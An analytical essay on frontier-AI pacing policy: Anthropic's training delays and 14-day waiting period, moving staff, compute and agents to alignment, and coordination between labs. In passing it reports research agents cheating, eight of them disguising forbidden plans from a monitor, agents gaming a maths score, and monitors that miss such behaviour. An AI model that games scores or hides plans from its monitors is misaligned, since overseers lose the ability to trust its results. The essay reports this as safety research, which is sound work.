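Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, which leaves the company to decide what counts as satisfactory. It seems to have used firmer tests that summer, when it stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two security incidents (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that teams that moved to security work had to meet set criteria before returning to their old jobs. If Anthropic published similar criteria for January, outsiders could judge whether it had restarted too early.

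The release pause concerns misuse classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests or answers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that these classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models. Better classifiers make it harder for customers to use a model for a cyberattack, but they do little about a model that speeds up research inside the company.

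Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, limiting its use while staff continued testing and strengthened their monitoring. The delay could slow automated research more than the release pause does. Outsiders don't know which model it was or how many researchers kept access, so they cannot estimate by how much.

Anthropic itself judges whether the classifiers are ready and whether pretraining can start. The embedded evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture could check those judgements and whether staff observe the waiting period. Johnson lists the evaluators and the waiting period among the company's changes, but does not say that checking the wait is part of the evaluators' job.

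### Whether the trigger prompted the measures

Amodei described the pretraining delay as a proactive step towards a higher standard of safety, and the waiting period as a first step towards preventing "full RSI", by which he means models building their successors without human intervention or understanding. He did not cite the threshold as a reason for either measure.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, notes that the waiting period came weeks after Anthropic said it had met its threshold. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports the delay alongside METR's finding that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

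A connection is plausible because the waiting period acts on the process that the threshold measures. But Anthropic was already working on the pace of AI development before its declaration. In a roadmap dated 19 October, it promised a policy framework on the subject by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Anthropic's scaling policy also did not call for any of the three measures.

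The measures also started at different times. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently" paused general releases, so the pause began before the public heard of it, and the company may have decided on it before 10 November. The 20 days between the declaration and the announcement could overstate how long Anthropic took to respond. The waiting period will have no effect until Anthropic finishes training another model that advances the frontier.

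### How much a waiting period can slow research

Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait than the one Anthropic has adopted. He proposes 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could extend that substantially. During the wait, a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to make later models more capable.

A simple formula gives the most that a wait could achieve. Suppose a developer produces a new generation of models every G weeks, and cannot start work on the next generation until it may use the latest one. A wait of W weeks lengthens the interval from G to G + W, so the number of generations per year falls by

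1 − G/(G + W) = W/(G + W)

If generations are 12 weeks apart, a 14-day wait cuts the rate by 2/14, or about 14%. A 60-day wait cuts it by about 42%, and a 90-day wait by about 52%.

The same wait has a larger effect when research is faster. If generations were four weeks apart, a 14-day wait would cut the rate of new generations by a third, and a 60-day wait would cut it by about two thirds. Even if AI reduced the research time to nothing, a developer that waited 60 days after each generation could produce only about six a year. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, quote Amodei's comparison of the wait to a "control rod", which absorbs neutrons in a nuclear reactor and keeps the chain reaction from running away.

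In practice, the wait would have a smaller effect because research would continue. Researchers could use the previous model, which may be almost as good as the new one. They could also run experiments they have already designed, prepare data and improve the software that trains the models.

The formula can allow for this. Let s be the speed of research with the new model divided by its speed with the old one. In a wait of W weeks, researchers using the old model complete work that would have taken W/s weeks with the new model. Each generation therefore arrives later by only

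W × (1 − 1/s) weeks

If the new model makes research 20% faster, s is 1.2, and a 14-day wait delays research by about two and a third days. The table below compares this case with a model that doubles the speed of research and with the upper limit from the simple formula. The table assumes that generations would be 12 weeks apart without a wait.

| Wait | Cut if new model makes research 20% faster | Cut if new model doubles the speed | Upper limit |
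|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3% | 8% | 14% |
| 60 days | 11% | 26% | 42% |
| 90 days | 15% | 35% | 52% |

A waiting period therefore slows research most when the new model is much better than the old one. A developer that makes many small improvements is slowed less, because its researchers are never working with a model much worse than the newest.

Forecasters have tried to estimate the total delay with simulations. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) assumes that a wait starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Gould and Bostock use the same underlying model, from the AI Futures Project, to estimate the effect on superintelligence.

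| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | About 2 weeks | About 2 months, for a wait of 60 to 90 days |
| AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months, for a wait of 60 to 90 days |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days, for a wait of 60 days |

The delay can be longer than a single wait because the developer has to wait again after each new AI model. Lifland's estimates are medians with wide ranges, and the model behind all of these figures failed to predict the acceleration that METR found in the autumn. Because both analyses use that model, they support each other less than they would if they used different ones.

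Even so, the delays seem short compared with the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped in September to gain for alignment work. A delay of 126 days is about a third of a year. To gain a full year, the waiting period would probably have to be several times longer than the one he proposes making law. The AI Futures Project has suggested that only models trained at least nine months earlier should assist with AI research.

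The proposed wait looks more useful as time for testing. Fourteen days could be enough for a quick investigation by embedded evaluators, and 60 to 90 days for most repeat audits, so the evaluators could report before the new model began contributing to its successor. Someone would still need the authority to extend the wait if the evaluators found a problem.

### When the wait begins and how to check it

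Anthropic's 14 days start "after training", which is imprecise because developers save intermediate versions of a model, called checkpoints, throughout training. Suppose Anthropic finishes training a model on 1 June, but its researchers have been using a checkpoint from 20 May that is nearly as capable. They could follow the rule as written after 1 June and still have had most of the benefit of the new model before the wait began.

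The rule also depends on the purpose of the research. For the first 14 days, Anthropic will not apply the new model to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". If an engineer asked the model to speed up a safety test, and the same code later sped up training, an evaluator would have to decide whether the work had been aimed at improving capabilities.

A proposal published on 11 November tries to make a wait easier to check. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests this procedure:

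1. The developer computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, for each checkpoint it may want to use, and files it with an auditor.
2. For a fixed number of days, staff may use that checkpoint only for safety testing. The period starts at 10 days and could rise to 90.
3. The developer may go on training the model in the meantime, but each later checkpoint needs its own hash and its own wait.
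4. In an emergency, the auditor may release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident.

The rule would cover a family of models as soon as any checkpoint in the family was substantially more capable than the last model to complete the waiting period. Staff would therefore be unable to use the 20 May checkpoint for research until its own waiting period had ended.

A hash proves which weights the developer had on a given date without revealing them, but it does not prove that nobody used them during the wait. To check that, the auditor would need records of which models ran on which chips and what staff asked the models to do. Embedded evaluators could plausibly see such records, so Anthropic could try this procedure without waiting for legislation.

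The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would start the wait later, when the developer releases the model publicly. AdamYedidia (2026) summarises his argument in *Dwarkesh on public model release*. Patel considers public release less dangerous than using the model to build its successor, so a developer that does not trust a model enough to release it should certainly not use it for research. He also worries about a growing gap between the models companies sell and those they keep to themselves. He cites a leaked letter from the investment fund Situational Awareness, which estimates that more than 70% of Anthropic's compute goes to training, experiments or the company's own use of Claude.

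Patel's rule would make Anthropic's release pause much more restrictive by barring the company from using a new model for capabilities research until it released that model to the public. The rule would also give a developer in a hurry a reason to release a model before its misuse classifiers were ready. An uneventful public release would also reveal little about the danger of using the model for research, since customers rarely let a model change how a company trains its successor. AdamYedidia shares this last doubt but still considers the rule a big improvement.

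### Whether six weeks is a substantial delay

Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because only a few months usually separate the leading American developers from each other, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six months to a year. If Anthropic led its nearest American rival by three months, making no progress for six weeks would use up almost half of that lead. It would use up about a quarter of a six-month lead over a Chinese developer, or about an eighth of a 12-month lead.

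Lifland estimates that the delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly understates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. If researchers discover a more efficient training method in December, a run that started in November might not be able to use it. A run that starts in January can use it from the beginning and could therefore recover some of the lost time.

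Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because they are measuring different delays. Anthropic may release its next generation of models six weeks late, which matters commercially, without much delaying when AI could do research without people.

The main purpose of the delay was to give Anthropic time to protect the model's weights, not to slow research. Nobody can steal the weights of a model that does not exist yet, so six weeks could help a great deal if the company used them to close a serious gap in its security. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), and the delay helped it move staff to security and monitoring. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were, because a company could fix 18,000 minor faults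 and still miss one that would let someone steal the weights.

Some readers doubted that Anthropic had given up anything. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the next six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the delay were a cover for racing ahead, someone at the company would probably reveal it. Evaluators could settle the question by comparing Anthropic's training schedule from before the decision with its records of the jobs it ran in November and December.

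Investors do not seem to have seen the delay as a serious loss. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, according to ABC News. This is weak evidence of what the delay cost, because other news may have moved the price. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that people in the industry had shared unconfirmed rumours over the weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption.

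### Pausing while competitors continue

The November measures do not commit Anthropic to a longer pause if its safeguards prove inadequate. In February 2026, the company replaced its promise to stop in that case with one that depends on its competitors. If it has a clear lead, it promises to delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it has used up the lead. Without a clear lead, it promises to delay only if every relevant competitor has strong safeguards and its own fall short of them.

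Anthropic therefore has no firm commitment to pause when a close competitor has weak safeguards. By Amodei's account, American companies are usually close to one another. Anthropic did not say its policy required the November delay, so the delay is some evidence that the company will go beyond its commitments when that means waiting a few weeks, but it gives little reason to expect a year-long pause.

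Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, thinks Anthropic should stop regardless of what its competitors do. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that if six more generations of Claude led to a model that Anthropic could no longer control, the 14-day waits would delay that model by at most 84 days, even if no progress happened during them. He also objects to Anthropic not adopting the 60 to 90 days on its own, because he thinks a company on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay that.

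Whether stopping alone would help depends on how much safer Anthropic is than the companies that would take its place. Roger Dearnaley, in a comment on StanislavKrym's post, imagines an 80% chance that things go right if Anthropic gets there first and a 60% chance if somebody else does. On those numbers, stopping alone makes the outcome worse. But supporters of a unilateral stop also expect it to raise awareness, which might lead the whole industry to slow down. Suppose things would go right 95% of the time after such a slowdown. If q is the probability that Anthropic's stop brings one about, stopping is the better choice when

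0.95q + 0.6(1 − q) > 0.8

which means that q must be above about 57%. If Anthropic's own chance of success were 65% instead of 80%, q would only have to be above about 14%. A small disagreement about Anthropic's safety can therefore reverse the conclusion.

Amodei believes that good choices can make the risks of AI very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is much less confident. He accepts that safeguards in practice deal with most of the problems of today's systems, but complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing, that the same will be true of future systems. Lifland also disagrees, and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than the American lead over China allows without an international agreement.

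Mowshowitz also criticises the strategy behind the measures, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". The idea is that Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and competitors copy it to attract staff and customers. Amodei says he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of some practice to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in it. He concedes that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field, but thinks a leader has more influence in raising other companies' standards.

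Mowshowitz replies that this encourages competitors to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety, and that the safety gains don't justify the race if even Anthropic's standards are "still woefully inadequate". Amodei admits that a company in second place can also set an example, so the strategy does not require Anthropic to keep its lead. The 14-day wait will be a useful test of the strategy. On its own, the wait slows one company's research by a few percent at most if each model is only slightly better than the last, so most of its value depends on whether other developers copy it and whether Anthropic lengthens it.

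## Moving staff, compute and AI agents to alignment research

A delay makes models safer only if somebody uses the extra time to improve alignment and security. A developer can do more of that work by reassigning staff, compute or the AI agents that already do part of its research. Agents are the quickest to move, since staff could redirect them within hours. But many alignment questions have no clear measure of success, so people have to check the agents' work, which could take months.

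### Staff

Anthropic moved staff in several rounds during 2026. Axios reports that about 150 product engineers went to its security, reliability and privacy teams, starting in April according to Fortune (2026). In the months before 30 November, dozens of technical employees also left Anthropic's main capability teams to work on safeguards, security or alignment. On that day, Constantin reported that more than 100 others were moving, including several of the company's most senior capabilities leads.

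Only this last move was reported to be under way after Anthropic declared on 10 November that its threshold had been met. The April transfers began seven months earlier and did not add to alignment research. The later figures combine alignment with security and safeguards, so the number of new alignment researchers could be well below 100.

Senior capabilities leads are especially useful because they know how the company trains its models. Someone who has run a large reinforcement learning job, for example, will know where extra alignment training would fit and what it might disrupt. Moving them also slows their former capabilities teams.

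A company can reassign someone in a day, but the person needs time to become useful in the new role. An engineer who moves to monitoring or sandbox security can probably contribute within two to four weeks, because the skills are similar. A capability researcher who is new to alignment has to learn what others have tried, choose a question and run experiments. Three to six months seems a reasonable estimate for a first usable result. If AI progress is running at double its baseline pace, that delay is equivalent to 6 to 12 months of baseline progress.

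Some projects take longer than that even when the goal is clear. Williams and Freund explain that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy ties its trigger to this kind of work by committing the company to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety projects. One roadmap goal, set on 19 February, was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks, ways of getting past a model's safeguards. The method had to do at least as well as the hundreds of participants in Anthropic's bug bounty programme combined.

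Anthropic completed this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). The goal had an unusually clear test of success, because Anthropic could compare its automated system's results with what the bounty hunters had found. The work still took 229 days, and AI progress at double its baseline pace would advance by about 15 months' worth in that time.

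### Compute

OpenAI made the best-known pledge of compute for alignment in July 2023. It promised to spend 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, on aligning AI systems much smarter than people. It set up a Superalignment team to lead the work, but dissolved the team in May 2024. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site and a secondary source, the 20% never fully materialised. Jan Leike's account is consistent with this. Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said when he left that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute.

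The pledge would have lost much of its value even if OpenAI had kept it, because it covered a share of only the compute the company had in 2023. If OpenAI's compute had tripled every year, 20% of the 2023 total would have been about 7% of the total in 2024, 2% in 2025 and less than 1% in 2026.

OpenAI's more recent commitment includes no figure. In August 2026, the company said it was "continuing to invest aggressively in alignment research". *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had shifted resources towards safety when it paused training. Outsiders cannot tell how large the shift was without knowing how OpenAI divided its compute before and after. They know little more about Anthropic, which dropped METR's planned check of how it divides its compute.

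Dean and Larsen (*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, 2026) propose that companies log all their computing work and publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks. They would count any work that makes models more capable as capabilities research, even if it also makes them safer. In one of their invented examples, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 4% for other research. Moving a quarter of the capabilities compute to alignment would raise the share for other research to 20% and leave capabilities research with 48%. Alignment research would have several times as much compute as before.

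Compute can move within a week. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, in the reinforcement learning work it analyses, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week. Chips allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips and that total use fell by about 2%.

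OpenAI's researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run. Restricting one model may therefore do little for alignment, because researchers will use the freed chips for whatever they already have planned. For alignment to benefit, the developer has to assign the chips to alignment research and have teams with experiments ready to run. Otherwise the chips will sit idle while the teams prepare. With experiments ready, one to three months to usable results seems plausible.

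### Agents that already do research

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work, counting eight hours as a day. A developer could in principle move much of this effort to alignment in an afternoon. Staff can move an agent to a different field by changing the instructions, files and permissions it receives at the start of a session. The model and the chips stay the same, and managers do not have to persuade researchers to leave projects they are enthusiastic about. Anthropic's 14-day wait would not prevent the switch, because it covers only research aimed at improving capabilities.

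The switch takes hours only if staff have already prepared secure environments, data and tests for alignment work. The agents also need guidance. OpenAI found that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. A company that redirected thousands of agents would need enough people who understood alignment to guide them, and those people would probably already be busy.

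### Experiments with automated alignment research

Two Anthropic experiments from 2026 show what agents can do with an alignment problem that has a clear score. In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, reported giving nine agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The problem resembles one that people will face if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and their score was the "performance gap recovered":

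PGR = (method's score − weak model's score) / (best possible score − weak model's score)

The best possible score is the strong model's score when researchers train it on correct answers. If the weak model scores 60% and the best possible score is 80%, a method that reaches 70% has a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. The comparison favours the agents somewhat, because two people working eight hours a day would have worked only 112 hours in that week. Still, 800 hours of a researcher's time would cost far more than $18,000.

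The methods did not work equally well in new settings. Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) reports in his newsletter, *Import AI 454*, that the best method scored 0.94 on new mathematics data and 0.47 on new coding data, with the coding result still double the human one. A second method worked for mathematics but failed for coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they applied the method badly, but also say the agents' ideas tend to depend on features of the particular models and data.

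The August experiment was broader. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten known failures. These included deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. For each failure, the procedure was roughly as follows:

1. Five agents read a survey of earlier research and proposed ways to train a small open model.
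2. A monitor, also running Opus 4.8, checked each agent's code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using benchmark questions as training data.
3. The agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
4. A separate program scored the result on three to five safety benchmarks and checked that the model had not become much worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.
5. The agents shared their results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

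Chen and colleagues then tested the leading methods on a benchmark the agents had never seen. For all ten failures, the top method did better than no extra training. The methods they selected also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while Anthropic paid the researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would therefore cost about $130, less than one researcher cost for an hour.

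However, the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues do not regard this as a direct comparison. They see the experiment as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

Another test came closer to what a developer would do after an AI research automation trigger, which is to use its current model to align a stronger successor. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Opus 4.8 to align, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. After training on the best set, which had about 2,400 examples, the early Opus 4.8 scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72%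 for the version Anthropic released. The audit used Petri, an open-source tool from 2025 that simulates situations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

The result is impressive for two and a half days' work, but the audit covered only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 had been trying to fix. Anthropic acknowledges that these failures were narrow compared with those that matter in production, and that nobody tested whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. If later training undid the improvements, the agents would have to repeat the work on each new version of the model.

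The two 2026 studies that compared agents with and without human ideas seem to disagree about how much people still contribute. Chen and colleagues ran 30 searches that started from a human idea and 30 that did not, and found no benefit from the human ideas. *Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026) found that people still played a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas. The results may differ because Chen's agents were improving scores on benchmarks that people had already chosen, whereas *Aligning Autoresearch* looked at how people and agents create benchmarks. Wen and colleagues also concluded that the main bottleneck for alignment research is shifting to designing good evaluations.

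### Problems without a clear score

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that alignment depends on many judgements that no benchmark can settle. They are most concerned about the overall assessment of whether the next model has hidden aims. A developer cannot safely test this by giving a powerful model the chance to do serious harm. Researchers therefore study substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and must judge how much these reveal about the powerful model. AI agents could produce convincing evidence that a dangerous model is safe even if none of them intends to deceive.

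Human review may miss the errors that matter most. If developers train agents to produce research that people approve of, the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones people overlook. Agents may also make mistakes that a reviewer would not think to look for. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model being tested that it is in a test.

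The agents may also have the faults they are supposed to study. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported method. In the April experiment, agents found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was often correct, so they could score well without solving the intended problem.

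Both experiments had scores and rules that researchers could use to check for cheating. Without them, a developer might rely on other agents to find cheating, but *Aligning Autoresearch* found that current agents were not good enough at this. A monitor that runs on the same model as the agent may also share its blind spots. Chen and colleagues used Opus 4.8 for both, so their 2.4% could be an underestimate.

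Even correct studies can mislead if they all depend on the same assumption. Suppose a developer starts with even odds that its next model has hidden aims, and each of ten reassuring studies halves those odds. If the studies are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten rely on one theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the studies show nothing, the probability is about 5%. Agents running on the same model are more likely than a varied group of people to produce studies that all fail for the same reason, and more studies from those agents would not remove the 5%.

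### How human review limits usable progress

Suppose a laboratory's agents produce N results a week that need human judgement, and its reviewers can check M. If the laboratory uses only results that somebody has checked, then

usable results per week ≤ min(N, M)

Suppose that before the trigger a laboratory produces 30 alignment results a week (N), and its ten reviewers can each check four, or 40 in total (M). The laboratory then moves many more agents to alignment, and N rises to 200. Usable results increase from 30 to at most 40 a week, because the reviewers can't check any more than that. The other 160 go into a backlog, which after 12 weeks contains 1,920 results, enough to occupy the reviewers for 48 weeks.

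The reviewers will be tempted to hurry. If they check 40 results a week, one in ten of which is wrong, and carefully catch 90% of the errors, they miss about 0.4 errors a week. If they hurry through 80 results a week and catch only half the errors, they miss four. The laboratory gets twice as many sound results, but ten times as many undetected errors.

There are better ways to increase M. If 20 people from the capability teams learned to review as well as the original 10, M would rise to 120. This may be the best reason to move staff and agents together, although the new reviewers would need months to learn the field. Better automatic tests would also help. If tests could settle three quarters of the 200 results, people would need to review only 50, and the backlog would grow by 10 a week instead of 160.

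The limit is weaker when agents are searching for the best solution to a single problem, because people may need to examine only the winner. Chen and colleagues' agents proposed 1,601 methods, but the team ran the final tests on only one method for each failure. The agents also had to write a short paper explaining each method before they saw its results, so that people could follow what they had tried. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a related approach for larger bodies of research, in which an agent produces a few new studies designed to capture the lessons of the whole collection. Reviewers would have less to read, but they would have to trust that the agent had not left out anything important.

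These considerations lead to the following rough estimates. The last column assumes double the baseline pace.

| What the developer moves | Time to move it | Lead time to usable results | Baseline progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers, to security and monitoring | Days | 1 to 2 months | 2 to 4 months |
| Researchers, to alignment | Days | 3 to 6 months | 6 to 12 months |
| Compute, with experiments ready | Up to a week | 1 to 3 months | 2 to 6 months |
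| Agents, to problems with a trusted score | Hours | 2 to 6 weeks | 1 to 3 months |
| Agents, to problems without one | Hours | Unknown, probably many months | Unknown |

The estimate of two to six weeks includes a few days for the agents' search. People would spend the rest checking the method, trying it on a production model and adding it to training. The estimate assumes that suitable benchmarks exist when the developer reaches its trigger.

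### Whether the trigger brings its own remedy

AI that can speed up AI research should also be able to speed up alignment research, because the two fields involve much of the same work. A developer that meets its trigger therefore has a large new supply of automated researchers when it needs them, and they improve as the models become more capable. OpenAI gives this as one reason for building automated researchers. Agents could help align each new generation of models before people trust it to work on the next.

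The argument holds even if agents can do only some of the work. Wen and colleagues point out that people who work on well-specified problems have less time for vaguer questions that need human judgement. They also hope that a general solution to the problem in their experiment would make it possible to train agents on questions without clear scores. Agents could then help with more of the work that now depends on people.

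The main objection is that capability research is easier to automate than alignment research. A researcher who wants a model to write better code can train it, test it and know within hours or days whether it has improved. Alignment researchers often have no such test. Chen and colleagues expect the difference to grow, because harder failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days. Their agents could try many methods because each took about 30 minutes to train. If each trial took three days, an agent running one trial at a time would complete only 28 in 12 weeks. Running trials in parallel would help, but would use more compute and leave fewer chances to learn from one trial before starting the next.

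A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose agents can do 80% of capability research and 40% of alignment research, and do their share ten times as fast as people. The speed-ups are then

capability research: 1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10) ≈ 3.6

alignment research: 1 / (0.6 + 0.4/10) ≈ 1.6

Capability research advances faster than alignment research even if the developer gives both fields as many agents as they can use. If agents finished their 40% of alignment research instantly, it would still go only about 1.7 times as fast, because people would do the other 60% at the old speed.

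Moving people makes more difference. If the developer doubled the number of people working on that 60%, and they could split the work evenly, alignment research would go about 2.9 times as fast. Taking agents away from capability research would narrow the gap further, and with no agents, capability research would return to its old speed. In this example, redirecting agents helps mainly by slowing capability research, so it has the same weakness as a pause if competitors continue.

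The percentages are invented, and a developer with good benchmarks for many alignment problems could do much better. But OpenAI warns that "we cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace", and says it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

I think the argument for a built-in remedy is right about known failures. A developer that meets its trigger should be able to put agents to work straight away on deception, jailbreaks and weaknesses in its monitoring, and to use some of the results within weeks. The argument is much less convincing about whether a more capable model has hidden aims. METR accepted Anthropic's low risk rating mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Once that reason no longer holds, the developer will need strong evidence about the models' aims, and people are less able to check this than any other kind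 of evidence agents produce.

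## Coordinating compute and pace among laboratories

A developer that pauses, or moves its agents from capability research to alignment, loses ground to competitors that do neither. If the leading laboratories accepted the same limits at the same time, none would lose ground to the others. Several of their leaders said in the second half of 2026 that they wanted something like this, but as of early December no laboratories had publicly agreed to limit compute.

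### What laboratories could limit

| Agreement | What each laboratory would promise | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | No training run above an agreed number of operations | Better algorithms achieve more with the same compute |
| Limit on automated capability research | Keep this work below an agreed share of its compute | Laboratories may disagree about which jobs count |
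| Shared pool for safety work | Contribute staff, compute or money to joint research | Does not slow capability research by itself |
| Common waiting period | Keep each new model out of capability research for a fixed time | Research continues with older models |
| Joint pause | Stop agreed kinds of work until safeguards improve | Someone has to decide when work may restart |

A cap on training compute is the simplest promise laboratories could make, but progress could remain fast despite it. At the doubled pace in Anthropic's illustration, algorithms improve by a factor of 27 in a year. If they kept improving at that rate after laboratories froze training compute, models would still advance each year by as much as they do in a year and a half at the baseline pace. The freeze would probably slow algorithmic research somewhat, because some methods work only at larger scales.

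The cap would also have to be low. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, often far fewer. These models included some that advanced the frontier. A cap at 10²⁶, the level at which California's SB 53 starts to apply, would have stopped few of them.

A limit on the share of compute used for automated research comes closer to what an AI research automation trigger measures. But a 40% limit would let a laboratory with 500,000 chips use 200,000 of them for this work, while a laboratory with 100,000 could use only 40,000. The larger laboratory would keep its advantage, so the smaller one might refuse to sign.

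A shared pool of compute for safety work would be the easiest to start. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* had already called on frontier laboratories to agree on safety principles and share safety research. The pool would help mainly if laboratories gave it compute they would otherwise have used for capabilities work.

### Proposals from 2023 to November 2026

In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked all laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months, and none did. Later that year, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed tying a pause to test results instead. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, describes their scheme as the most developed proposal of its kind. It has five steps:

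1. Developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the capability and find ways to make it safer.
5. Work resumes once the models meet safety thresholds defined in advance.

A research trigger could replace the failed test. Anthropic's declaration of 10 November would then have stopped similar work at its competitors too. A company would have one less reason to delay checking whether it had crossed its own threshold, since declaring it would no longer mean falling behind. But a company that was already behind would have a reason to declare early and stop the leaders. The scheme would therefore need a common threshold and somebody other than the developer to confirm that it had been crossed.

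On 4 June 2026, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's condition was for well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop on the same terms. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, nobody could then confirm that rivals had stopped, and there was no agreed threshold and no body to oversee a pause. Anthropic promised to convene discussions on these problems.

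Employees of the laboratories took up the idea on 28 July in a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including senior executives. They wanted tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The petition requests US support for an international effort to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in Engadget's *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*. OpenAI helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The company's statement of support, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, placed the need for pacing "at some point in the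 future".

In September the proposals became more immediate. In a letter dated 4 September (New York State Assembly, 2026), the state lawmakers behind three AI safety laws urged laboratories to establish a mutually agreed pacing framework at once. A week later, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company could coordinate a voluntary pause or slowdown with its rivals. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) adds that Altman expected agreement to be difficult because some competitors might refuse.

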